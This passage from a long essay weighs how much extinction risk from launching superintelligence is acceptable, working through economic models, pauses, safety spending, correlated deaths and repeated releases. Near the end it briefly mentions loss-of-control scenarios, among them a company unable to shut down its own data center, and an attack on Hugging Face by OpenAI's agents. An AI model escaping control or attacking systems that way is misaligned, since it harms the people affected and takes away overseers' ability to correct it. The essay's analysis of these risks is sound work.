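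His second model has a single decision, whether to launch AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. Launching AI either raises growth to 10 percent or makes everyone infinitely rich immediately, but it may kill everyone first. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

| How fast extra consumption loses value | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and half the death rate |
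|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2, even infinite wealth raises welfare only from 6 to 7. That gain would justify a risk of at most one in seven if people would otherwise stay as rich as they are now. But ordinary growth of 2 percent would provide half of that gain anyway, after discounting for the time it takes, so the limit falls to one in 14.

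Longer lives raise the limit because a person who is already rich gains little from another car but can enjoy another year of life as much as the last one. With Jones's discount rate of 1 percent, halving the death rate makes the rest of a person's life worth a third more, which would justify a 25 percent risk even without economic growth. So when γ is 2 or more, almost all of the case for accepting a risk above a few percent comes from medicine.

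Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the limit. With infinite wealth and γ at 2, a lower discount rate cuts the limit from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if death rates stay the same, but raises it from 30 to 91 percent if they fall by half, because all later generations would live longer too. The rise to 91 percent assumes that if people don't launch the AI now, no later generation will get those longer lives.

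### A ban and a delay

A permanent ban on superintelligence would give up all of its benefits, while a pause would give up only those that people would have gained while waiting. People who die during the pause would still miss all of them. Jones acknowledges in his conclusion that it may be best to delay until nobody can reduce the risk any further.

In Bostrom's now-or-never model, a launch that would add 20 years to an average of 40 remaining years is better than a permanent ban at any risk below 33 percent. If a ten-year pause would make the launch completely safe, about 9 percent of people would die during the pause and miss the extra 20 years. The average loss from waiting would therefore be 1.8 years, compared with 20 under a permanent ban, so launching immediately would be better than waiting only if the risk were below 3 percent.

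With a 10 percent risk, then, the same benefit justifies rejecting the ban and accepting the pause. If the pause had a one-in-ten chance of becoming permanent, the average loss from it would double to about 3.6 years, but pausing would still be better than launching now. If ten years of research would cut the risk only from 10 to 9 percent, however, the loss from waiting would be slightly larger than the gain.

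The difference between never launching and delaying is even larger in Jones's second model. With γ at 2 and AI that raises growth without extending lives, never launching is best only if the risk exceeds 4.9 percent, while a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about 0.2 percentage points. If AI would also halve the death rate, the limit for never launching rises to 29 percent, and the reduction needed to justify a year's delay is at most about 0.65 points. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds pauses to the model. After an error in its code was fixed in August 2025, a pause was best under some assumptions.

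The plane comparison could describe either a pause or a ban, because a traveller who refuses to board may catch the next flight or never fly again. It supports waiting for a safer plane much better than it supports giving up air travel.

Gan has estimated how much value the customers of AI companies would lose from a pause. The plan to spend a year on safety first would take away 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, and all of it over the first two. If safety research were as productive as the AI Futures Project's judgments suggest, seven and a half months would be enough, and customers would lose about 4 percent over five years. These figures cover services such as writing code and answering questions, so they don't count people who would die waiting for a cure.

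### Paying to reduce the risk

People could also pay to make AI safer without giving it up. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts from the Covid pandemic, when Americans reduced their economic activity by nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of those at risk. Jones doesn't claim this was the right amount. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person.

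In Jones's main case, AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction after a decade. Safety spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's entire GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones calculates that Americans should spend 15.8 percent of GDP on safety every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent. He also ran the model ten million times with different assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs. In a third of the runs, it was zero because the risk was too small or too hard to reduce.

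These results ignore future generations. They also allow for money becoming more valuable as people give up more of it, so Jones isn't just multiplying by $10 million. The weak point is that nobody has measured how much safety the money would buy. If spending were one-fifth as effective as in his main case, the best amount to spend would be zero. A government could learn more by starting with a much smaller budget, since safety research could not quickly absorb 8 percent of American GDP, which is over $2 trillion a year.

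Even so, the estimate weakens an inference people often draw from the plane comparison, that we should stop whenever a risk is too high to ignore. A traveller has to refuse a dangerous flight because she can't pay to repair the plane, but a government can often reduce a danger while keeping most of the benefit.

### Other threats to humanity

Waiting also prolongs other dangers, such as nuclear war, that a superintelligence might help prevent. Philosophers and economists distinguish state risks, which build up as long as humanity remains in a dangerous situation, from step risks (or transition risks), which come from a particular change, such as launching the first superintelligence. A longer wait reduces the step risk if safety research makes progress, but adds to the state risks.

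Gan credits an early version of this trade-off to a 2021 model by Binder. In the model, humanity faces a constant yearly extinction risk, b, from everything except AI. A safe superintelligence would end that risk, and an unsafe one would kill everyone. Let p be the risk of launching, which falls at a rate r. Waiting a little longer improves the chance of a safe launch at the rate rp, but humanity may be destroyed first, which costs b(1 − p). The best time to launch is when the two are equal, at

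p = b / (b + r).

This is almost Bostrom's timing rule, with the extinction rate of humanity in place of the death rate of individuals. Humanity is much less likely to die out in a given year than a person is to die, so the best wait is much longer. With a background risk of 0.1 percent a year and a launch risk that falls by 10 percent a year, people should launch once the launch risk reaches about 1 percent. Starting from 20 percent, that takes 29 years, compared with eight months in Bostrom's basic model. Waiting that long would raise humanity's chance of survival from 80 to about 96 percent.

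A government that fears for its own survival may want to launch sooner. If it thinks it has a 1 percent chance of being destroyed each year, it does best to launch once the risk from launching falls to about 9 percent. Safety research could then backfire. A technique that cut the risk from 12 to 5 percent might lead the government to launch right away, even though the rest of humanity would be better off waiting for 1 percent.

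In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guesses that a superintelligence launched in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that researchers would need about 50 years to make one safe. On these guesses, a year's delay would lower the risk by about one percentage point. For other dangers he uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice*, which put the existential risk from nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage at about 1 in 1,000 each per century, and from natural disasters and natural pandemics at about 1 in 10,000 each. Together these dangers add about 0.003 percentage points of risk a year, roughly 1/300 of the reduction from delay.

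New technologies are a stronger reason to hurry. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 from unforeseen risks of human activity and 1 in 50 from other human-caused risks. Together these come to about 8 percent, close to his 10 percent for AI. Spread evenly over the century, that is only about 0.08 percentage points a year. McAleese estimates that safety research lowers the risk from AI by a point a year, so on his figures a delay looks worthwhile. But the other dangers may be concentrated in a few decades, and McAleese's estimate is a guess. If safety research lowered the risk by only 0.05 points a year, waiting would make extinction more likely.

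He thinks it would be best to delay dangerous technologies in general, including engineered viruses, and speed up protective ones. Developing superintelligence first, to protect people from the other dangerous technologies, would leave less time to make it safe.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, doubt that slowing technology in general would make catastrophe less likely. Suppose the world has to pass through 50 years of development in which the risk of catastrophe is 0.1 percent a year, or about 5 percent in total. If technology advanced twice as fast, this period would last 25 years and the total risk would be half as large. If technology stopped halfway, the yearly risk would continue indefinitely, and a catastrophe would eventually be almost certain.

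They also expect wealth to make people safer. Poor societies accept dangerous technologies because they badly need the goods these technologies produce, while rich societies can afford to give up some consumption for safety. Risk may therefore rise and then fall as an economy grows, as some kinds of pollution have. In one of their simulations, humanity has about a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely, and jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points.

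2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog post about a later version of the paper, concludes that freezing progress "mathematically guarantees eventual catastrophe". That conclusion applies to a permanent freeze in a world that is already dangerous. At a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, a two-year pause adds about 0.2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, which a modest improvement in AI safety could outweigh.

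The argument also depends on the danger coming from technologies that people already have. If the danger comes from launching new ones, a faster pace may not help. Ten experiments that each carry a 1 percent risk have a combined risk of almost 10 percent, whether they take five years or ten. Doing them faster is worse if scientists learn less between them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that when the danger comes from the experiments themselves, never doing them is safest. The revised *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) concludes that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may easily be high, but that is compatible with pausing one dangerous technology while medicine and energy research continue. The 2024 version explicitly leaves room for well-targeted safety measures. Its optimistic conclusion also depends on governments regulating sensibly as they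 get richer, which is far from certain.

### What narrower AI could deliver

All of these models count benefits that people might get without superintelligence. Decker writes that developing AGI is the only plausible way to prevent death, but gives no evidence. Jones points out that AI already helps scientists predict the shapes of proteins and discover drugs. A pause on superintelligence wouldn't have to stop them from using those systems.

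The acceptable risk from superintelligence depends heavily on how much of its benefit narrower AI could provide. In Jones's model with γ at 2, superintelligence that raised growth to 10 percent and halved the death rate would justify a 29 percent risk. If narrower AI could safely achieve half of that reduction in the death rate, the acceptable risk would drop to about 18 percent. If narrower AI could safely achieve the whole reduction, the acceptable risk would be about 4 percent, because superintelligence would add only faster growth.

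Drug development offers a fairly direct test of how much would be lost by waiting. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, often because they don't work in people as they did in animals. If drugs designed with today's AI succeed much more often over the next few years, narrower systems may be able to deliver a large share of the benefits. If they keep failing because scientists don't understand human biology well enough, a more capable AI might help, but it would probably need many slow experiments too. Researchers could also track how much more they get from existing models in the years after release. Steady gains would mean that less is lost by pausing than it seems.

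### How much longer people would live

Jones assumes that AI could halve the death rate, and Bostrom assumes that it could keep people as healthy as 20-year-olds. Neither tries to show how likely these outcomes are.

Halving the death rate would also do less than Jones's model suggests. He gives everyone the same 1 percent risk of death each year, so halving it doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. But an adult's risk of death actually doubles about every eight years. Halving it at every age would make a person about as likely to die as someone eight years younger, and would add roughly seven years to the average remaining life. At Jones's discount rate, seven extra years justify a risk of about 12 percent, compared with 25 percent for his doubled lifespan. Curing all cancer would add only about three years to life expectancy, because most of those saved would soon die of something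 else. Medicine would have to slow or reverse aging to add centuries.

Someone who values every future year equally might not care much how likely a launch is to extend life. If it had only a one-in-ten chance of giving people 1,400 years and otherwise left them with 40, the average would be 176 years, and the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97 percent to 77 percent. But for someone who discounts later years by 3 percent a year, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 44 percent to about 7 percent.

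Evidence about aging could therefore change many people's verdicts, and scientists can collect it before anyone builds superintelligence. The most useful result would be a treatment that makes old animals biologically younger and substantially extends their lives, followed by signs of the same effect in people. A treatment that worked in mice but not in dogs or monkeys would be discouraging. Trials that wait for people to die would take decades, so researchers need measures of aging that reliably predict how long people will live. If such treatments arrived without superintelligence, they would make much longer lives more plausible but weaken the reason to hurry to build it.

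### Who would benefit

The gains from growth would be worth most to poor people. In Jones's first model with γ at 2, the average American should refuse AI that raises growth to 10 percent at a yearly extinction risk of 2 percent. Someone who consumes half as much should accept it, because extra consumption matters more to them, while someone who consumes twice as much should refuse it even if the risk were 1 percent. But this assumes everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. If most of the new wealth went to people who are already rich, it would add little to welfare, and the acceptable risk would be lower for everyone.

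Medical benefits could also reach poorer countries late. Effective combination treatment for HIV became available in rich countries in 1996, but by the end of 2003 only about 2 percent of the people who needed it in sub-Saharan Africa were getting it. Suppose treatments from superintelligence reached Malawi ten years after they reached California. If superintelligence were launched now, Malawians would face the full risk of extinction immediately, but they would get the treatments no sooner than if it were launched ten years later and everyone shared the benefits at once. They would have good reason to prefer the later launch, particularly if it were safer.

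Promises to share the benefits are weak evidence that new treatments would reach poor countries quickly. Contracts that let factories in those countries make the treatments cheaply, with money set aside to deliver them, would be much stronger evidence. Governments could test these arrangements on drugs that AI has already helped to design by measuring how many years pass between the first patient's treatment in a rich country and widespread use in a poor one.

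## From one person's risk to everyone dying at once

Jones and Bostrom both calculate how much risk a typical person should accept, then use the answer as a guide for humanity. Economists often work this way. In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich (2016) note that models of climate disasters usually treat society as one representative person weighing her own losses. But a gamble that is good for each person may not be good for humanity as a whole.

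Suppose that eight billion people each face a separate 10 percent chance of death, as if each boarded a different plane. About 800 million of them will die, and the total will almost certainly be within 100,000 of that figure, because the good and bad luck of so many people nearly cancels out. Now suppose they all share one risk, a 10 percent chance that everyone dies and a 90 percent chance that nobody does. Each person's risk and the expected number of deaths are the same as before, but the actual number of deaths will be either zero or eight billion.

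Whether correlation makes a risk better or worse depends on what people care about. In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four choosing among four planes, one of which is defective. If each takes a different plane, one will die and the other three will grieve. If they fly together, they have a 25 percent chance of all dying, and otherwise they all live. Schelling thought they should fly together. By contrast, the American president and vice president fly separately, because the country needs one of them to survive. If each flight had a one-in-a-million chance of crashing, separate flights would roughly double the chance of losing at least one leader, but would cut the chance of losing both to one in a trillion. Extinction would leave no survivors to suffer the grief that worried Schelling, but it would also leave nobody to take over.

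### Adding up individual prospects

If one option gives every person better prospects than another, it seems perverse to choose the other. Economists call this principle ex ante Pareto. Under a related principle, two options are equally good if everyone's prospects are equally good under both. Each person faces the same 10 percent risk whether people die separately or together, so the related principle implies that the two cases are equally bad.

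In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that makes this conclusion hard to avoid. *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, 2012) explains that he combined ex ante Pareto with the assumption that society should rank risky options by their expected social welfare. Together these imply that social welfare is a weighted sum of people's utilities, with a fixed weight for each person. If all the weights are equal, the eight-billionth death is as bad as the first. The expected value of a sum doesn't depend on whether its parts vary together, so correlation between people's risks makes no difference.

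Suppose a government could turn the 10 percent risk of everyone dying together into a separate 11 percent risk for each person. Humanity would be sure to survive, but every person would be more likely to die, and expected deaths would rise by 80 million. If people care only about their own lives, anyone who favors this trade must accept a choice that is worse for each of them. But if people would gladly accept the extra danger so that humanity survives, their prospects aren't worse by their own standards, and the principle against making everyone's prospects worse doesn't forbid the trade.

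The correlated risk would cause less grief. If everyone faced a separate 10 percent risk of death, someone with 20 close friends and relatives would have an 88 percent chance of losing at least one of them. With a correlated risk, she would either keep all of them or die when they did. So on a person-affecting view that counts grief but gives no weight to humanity's survival, a 10 percent chance of extinction would be better than eight billion separate 10 percent risks.

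Ex ante Pareto is also a poor guide when people disagree about the odds. Suppose Ann thinks a launch has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone and would otherwise add 2 years to the 40 she has left. Ben, who also has 40 years left, puts the risk at 60 percent but expects 100 extra years if everyone survives. Both expect to live longer if the launch goes ahead, so they agree to it. But if Ben is right about the danger and Ann is right about the benefit, the launch cuts their remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 17. Economists call this kind of agreement spurious unanimity, and some argue that it shouldn't count in favor of a policy.

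### Aversion to catastrophes

Austria held two days of national mourning after 155 people died in a train accident at Kaprun, but few people would call the country's 552 road deaths in 2010 a catastrophe. Stefánsson, in *Catastrophic Risk*, uses this contrast to ask whether deaths are worse when they happen together.

Ralph Keeney, a decision analyst, defined the idea precisely in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980). By his definition, if two risks have the same expected number of deaths, the more catastrophic one has a smaller chance of killing more people. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is more catastrophic than one certain death. Someone averse to catastrophes would choose the certain death. She would also choose the certain deaths of 800 million people over a 10 percent chance of extinction, even though that gamble has a 90 percent chance of killing nobody.

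The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends a version of this attitude. He would rather remove a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths than prevent 200 certain deaths, because he thinks losing about two-thirds of the American population would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people. Survivors would have to manage without most of the doctors, farmers and engineers they depended on.

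Keeney proved that aversion to catastrophes conflicts with wanting to spread risk equally. Suppose two people are in danger. Under one plan, one of them will certainly die and the other is safe. Under another, each has a separate 50 percent chance of death. Someone who wants to spread the risk equally will prefer the separate chances. These lead to no deaths a quarter of the time, one death half the time, and two deaths a quarter of the time. If D(n) is how bad n deaths are, her preference means that

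¼ D(0) + ½ D(1) + ¼ D(2) < D(1), or ½ D(0) + ½ D(2) < D(1).

So she must prefer a 50 percent chance of two deaths to one certain death, which is the opposite of aversion to catastrophes. If she reasons the same way about larger and larger groups, she will prefer a 10 percent chance of extinction to 800 million certain deaths.

She can avoid this result if she judges outcomes by more than the number of deaths. If she counts singling out one person for death as a separate wrong, she can object to that and still fear large disasters. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2018), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, add that Keeney's proof assumes independent risks, which limits its relevance to real catastrophes. With superintelligence, fairness in this sense doesn't help people choose between separate and correlated deaths, because everyone bears the same 10 percent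 risk either way.

Experiments give only modest support for the idea that people dislike concentrated deaths. An early test of Keeney's theory, *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, found that most participants were averse to catastrophes, but later studies have mostly found the opposite. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results published between 1981 and 2012. People preferred the more catastrophic risk in 13 of them and the less catastrophic one in three, and the remaining three were mixed.

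Wording explains some of the variation. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants imagined a disease that threatened 600 people. When the choice was between 400 certain deaths and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would die, 78 percent took the gamble. When the researchers described the same options in terms of lives saved, 72 percent chose the certain outcome. Most of the studies on the list involved fewer than 1,000 lives, so they are weak evidence of what people think about eight billion.

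People who fear extinction needn't be averse to catastrophes in general. Suppose they must choose between 400 million certain deaths and a 10 percent chance of four billion, with humanity surviving either way. Someone who prefers the certain deaths is averse to concentrated deaths, while someone who cares only about the expected number of deaths and humanity's survival will be indifferent. Stefánsson notes another difficulty with Keeney's definition. It needs precise probabilities, and nobody has those for AI.

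### Deciding with full information

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that we should sometimes reject an option even though it gives everyone better prospects. In their example, two ten-year-old boys will go blind unless a stranger treats them. One medicine would leave both with a considerable visual impairment, valued at 0.8 on a scale where full sight is 1. The other would give one boy full sight and leave the other severely impaired, at 0.65, with each boy equally likely to be the one who gets full sight. The risky medicine gives each boy a higher expected value, 0.825, so it is better by the ex ante Pareto principle.

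Teresa cares especially about whoever ends up worse off. If she knew that Bill would be the unlucky one, she would choose the safer medicine rather than give Adam full sight and leave Bill worse off. She would make the same choice if she knew it would be Adam. She can therefore work out now that she would choose the safer medicine whatever full information showed, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose it now.

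The same reasoning could rule out separate gambles with superintelligence. Suppose eight billion people with 40 years left could each take a separate 10 percent risk of immediate death in return for 20 extra years if they survive. Each person's life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 54. But someone with full information would see a list of 800 million people who would lose 40 years each so that the rest could gain 20. Anyone unwilling to sacrifice the people on that list should refuse the gambles even without knowing their names, because there will be such a list whoever is on it.

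There is no such list when the risk is correlated. With full information, people would refuse the launch if they knew it would kill everyone and go ahead if they knew it would help everyone, so neither choice is best in both cases. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve therefore say that their argument implies nothing about cases where everyone's outcomes are perfectly correlated. Someone who relied on that argument alone would oppose separate gambles that leave 7.2 billion survivors, but would have no objection to an equally large risk of extinction.

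### The objection to footnote 21

Bostrom addresses the difference between separate and correlated deaths in footnote 21, where he explains that the risk in his models is the probability of everyone dying or, more generally, the expected fraction of the population that dies at launch. His now-or-never model therefore gives the same result for a 97 percent chance that everyone dies as for a launch certain to kill 97 percent of people so that the rest can live 1,400 years. Both raise the average remaining life from 40 years to 42.

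A reader of the online version objected that almost everyone would find the certain killing horrible, because it would mean about 7.8 billion deaths for the benefit of 240 million people. The reader argued that the gamble on extinction is even worse for anyone who cares at all about future generations, because the 240 million survivors of the killing could have descendants and rebuild. On this argument, the gamble must be unacceptable if the killing is.

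The reader also tried to remove other reasons for treating the two cases differently. If it seems unfair for someone to choose the survivors, a lottery could choose them, and it could pick whole groups of relatives and friends to avoid separating families. If superintelligence would bring benefits besides long life, the survivors could have those too.

Bostrom replied that the model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, which doesn't make the risk acceptable. For example, it doesn't account for how the benefits are distributed, or for how extra years may matter less to someone who already has many. This is a good answer to anyone who treats 97 percent as a recommendation, but the reader could make the same objection to his more detailed models. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent of its current value each year, the best time to launch under the basic timing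 model is after about nine years, at a risk of 32 percent. In expected deaths, that is equivalent to killing more than 2.5 billion people with certainty.

Bostrom also suggested that killing a random part of the population might be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the results were equally good or bad. Many people think it is worse to kill someone deliberately than to expose them to a risk. An ambulance driver who speeds through a town is not a murderer, even if he hits someone. But this defense gets weaker as the risk rises, and a driver who was 97 percent sure he would hit someone could hardly call the death an accident.

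His other reply was that a lottery gives people equal chances but very unequal outcomes, whereas extinction leaves nobody better off than anyone else. On its own, that is a strange point in favor of extinction, since the outcomes are equal only because everyone is dead. The defender can make a better case using Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's argument. In the certain killing, some people die so that others can live longer, but in the gamble everyone wins or loses together, so nobody can complain of having been sacrificed for someone else.

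A defender could add that people often accept a policy that is sure to kill someone if it benefits others and the deaths are few enough. If a vaccine killed one person in a million but protected everyone else from a dangerous disease, giving it to the whole world would kill about 8,000 people, and many governments would still approve it. So the objection is much stronger against a 32 percent risk than against a tiny one.

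The objection shows that a higher average life expectancy can't justify a launch by itself, because the certain killing raises the average just as much. It doesn't reveal any mistake in Bostrom's arithmetic. A defender of the launch can consistently reject the killing and accept the gamble, but only by giving more weight to fairness, or to the difference between killing people and risking their deaths, than to the survival of humanity.

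### What people hope will outlast them

A heart patient can write a will before her operation. If she dies, her children can inherit the house, her colleagues can finish her research, and her friends can remember her, but none of this is possible if everyone dies.

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler asked people to imagine living out a normal life while knowing that the Earth would be destroyed thirty days after their death. He thought many of them would lose interest in much of what they do, even though they would not die any sooner. For instance, looking for a cancer cure that might take a century to find would seem pointless. If he is right, people alive now have a stake in humanity's survival that is separate from their wish to go on living.

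The break-even risk can be much lower when failure would kill everyone and not only the person deciding. Suppose a woman has 40 years left and could gain 20 more. If surgery puts only her own life at stake, she should accept a risk of up to 20 / (20 + 40), or 33 percent. Now suppose she cares as much about her family, her work and her country outlasting her as about her own 40 years. If the launch of superintelligence offered her the same 20 years, but failure would kill her and destroy all of these, her limit would be 20 / (20 + 40 + 40), or 20 percent. So she could reasonably accept surgery at a 25 percent risk but refuse a launch at the same risk. If success would give her 1,400 years, though, her limit would fall only from 97 to 95 percent.

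A strict person-affecting view might leave out these hopes, because the person who holds them won't be alive to see them disappointed. But many people buy life insurance for the sake of a future they won't see, so it would be odd to say that future doesn't matter to them.

### Later generations

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a bigger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Schubert (2018) explained in a talk that Parfit disagreed because extinction would also destroy humanity's entire future.

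With eight billion people, the war that kills 99 percent would cause 7.92 billion deaths, and killing everyone would add only another 80 million. But if the survivors recovered, their descendants could eventually number 10^16, according to an estimate Häggström takes from Bostrom. Even if the survivors had only a 1 percent chance of recovering, killing them too would cause an expected loss of descendants over 12,000 times as large as the first 7.92 billion deaths. In Häggström's example of a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, counting those possible people equally raises the expected loss from 8,000 lives to 10 billion.

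A defender of the person-affecting view can reply that people who never exist lose nothing, so the difference between 99 and 100 percent of people dying is just 80 million more deaths. This reply avoids the difficulty of explaining why, if the absence of a happy person is a loss, couples have no duty to have as many happy children as they can.

But the view has its own difficulties. If everyone became sterile, humanity would end without anyone having to die early. On a strict person-affecting view, this would be bad only because it harmed people now alive, such as those who wanted children or had nobody to look after them in old age. Many people think something else would be lost too.

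In his 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom took the impersonal view and argued that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying technological development by over 10 million years. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, raising the chance of reaching that future by one percentage point is worth about 10 million years of it.

Bostrom already accepted in his 2003 essay that someone who cares only about existing people should give more weight to speed, and he still cites that essay for the impersonal view in his 2026 paper, so he has not simply changed his mind. The choice between the two views can therefore change the best delay from months to millions of years, far more than any plausible revision to the rate of safety progress would.

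### How people judge extinction

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's prediction about what most people think. They asked people to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that kills 100 percent. They lowered Parfit's 99 percent to 80 to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked no catastrophe first and extinction last then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80 percent or between 80 and 100 percent.

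The researchers randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to five versions of the question. The first was the plain version. In the second the victims were zebras, and in the third the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. In the fourth, the researchers reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences and explained that survivors could recover. In the fifth, they told participants that humanity would have a very long and much happier future unless it went extinct. They repeated all five versions with 855 Americans, and used the plain and happy-future versions with 196 Oxford students and 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause.

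The table gives the percentage who thought that the difference between 80 and 100 percent was greater.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
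| Long, happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about most people, at least when they answered the plain question. Schubert and colleagues think that sympathy for the victims draws people's attention to the immediate deaths and away from the future. The zebra results fit this explanation in both countries. The sterility results support it less strongly, because they did not differ statistically significantly from the plain version's results in the American sample.

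The reminder doubled the percentage in both countries, so many people apparently hadn't thought about later generations without it. But participants may also have guessed from the reminder which answer the researchers expected. In the happy-future version, humanity also recovered fully after 80 percent of people had died, which may have changed some answers by removing doubts about recovery. The percentages leave out everyone who gave a different ranking, including about a third of the Oxford students who saw the plain version.

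When people refuse to board a plane that might crash, they are thinking about the passengers, not future generations. If future generations also count, the case for refusing a similar risk to humanity is stronger than the plane comparison suggests.

No later study seems to have repeated the comparison between 80 and 100 percent, but Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked related questions in the United States and China in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. Between 66 and 70 percent of participants in three surveys said that extinction within about a century would be bad. The 2019 study found 78 percent among Americans, but it offered only "bad" and "not bad" as answers, while the new surveys also offered "neither good nor bad". American participants' strongest reasons for calling extinction bad included the loss of all human progress, a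 duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who died. So people who are shown a list of possible reasons do care about more than the immediate deaths.

They still don't put extinction above everything else. The median American thought it had a 5 percent chance of happening this century but would need a 30 percent chance to become society's highest priority. In China the figures were 15 and 40 percent. Another group of Americans ranked preventing extinction sixth of eight social goals, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

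Coleman and colleagues then tried to change these priorities with a comparison. Before asking about extinction, they asked some participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be for preventing it to become the highest priority. The median probability people required for extinction fell from 20 to 9.5 percent. But these participants were no more willing than others to put preventing extinction ahead of health care or education. Comparisons with planes and revolvers might similarly change the risk people call acceptable without changing what they want governments to do.

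## Risks that cannot be undone or are taken repeatedly

Death is as final for an airline passenger as extinction is for humanity, but other people can learn from a plane crash. In 1954 two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air within three months of each other, killing everyone aboard. Investigators raised wreckage from the sea and repeatedly pressurized another Comet's cabin with water until it split. They concluded that metal fatigue had caused the crashes. Designers of later jets built stronger cabins, and flying is safe today partly because people learned from such crashes.

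AI developers can't make superintelligence safe by trial and error, the way the aviation industry made flying safe. If a failure caused human extinction, nobody would be left to investigate it. After a permanent loss of control, people might find out exactly what had gone wrong, but they could no longer correct it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, concludes that inspectors must estimate the danger in advance, because checking afterwards is useless when a single failure is irreversible.

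It may also be hard to tell when control has been permanently lost. The AI Futures Project mentions early signs, such as a chief executive who can no longer turn off the company's own data center, and late ones, such as a billion deaths. A government that waited for the late signs might no longer be able to respond.

People can still learn from smaller failures, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. But those lessons help only if a fatal failure would resemble the smaller ones.

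### How repeated risks add up

A traveller who survives a dangerous flight can refuse the next one, but AI companies keep releasing new models, so accepting the risk of one release in effect means accepting a policy of taking it repeatedly. If each of n independent releases has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 2 percent per release, that chance reaches about 51 percent after 35 releases. This is why Häggström warns against accepting Aaronson's 2 percent again for every new model.

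The same is true of risks that people accept month by month. A risk of 1 percent a month comes to about 11 percent over a year and passes 50 percent in the sixth year.

Someone who would accept a total risk of 2 percent should divide it among all the releases. Split evenly among 35 releases, it allows each a risk of about 1 in 1,700. However, repeated risks don't have to add up to near certainty. If the first release had a 2 percent risk and each later one had half the risk of the one before, the total would stay below 4 percent however many releases followed.

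### What people can infer from surviving

The formula assumes that the releases are independent, so surviving one is no evidence about the risk of the next. Releases by the same few companies, using similar methods, are unlikely to be independent.

Suppose that AI is either harmless, with no risk from any release, or dangerous, with a 4 percent risk from each. If the two are equally likely, the first release has a 2 percent risk, as before. But every safe release makes it more likely that AI is harmless. After 34 safe releases, the chance that AI is dangerous has fallen from 50 to 20 percent, and the next release has only a 0.8 percent risk.

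Risk can rise with each safe step. Suppose each model is one step more capable than the last, and developers will lose control at one of the next 50 steps, each equally likely. The first step has a 2 percent risk. After 34 safe steps, only 16 are left, so the next has a 1 in 16 risk, or about 6 percent.

| Relation between the risks | Risk of the first release | Risk of the 35th, after 34 safe ones | Total risk of 35 releases |
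|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2% | 2% | 51% |
| AI is either harmless or dangerous | 2% | 0.8% | 38% |
| Control fails at an unknown level of capability | 2% | 6% | 70% |

The second row is a reasonable model of minor updates to a system that people have used for a year. The third row is closer to the danger from superintelligence. METR's low risk estimate for Anthropic's models rested mainly on their limited abilities, so surviving those models is weak evidence that a much more capable one would be safe.

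People who survive many releases should think it somewhat more likely that those releases were safe. Some people doubt that survival is evidence of anything, since nobody could have observed the alternative. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner couldn't have noticed any other result, but he should still suspect that they meant to miss, and the same reasoning applies to people who survive the releases.

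### Waiting for news

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied irreversible decisions, such as whether to develop a natural area that nobody could restore. They showed that a planner who replaces every uncertain outcome with its average will go ahead too readily, because that calculation leaves out option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known.

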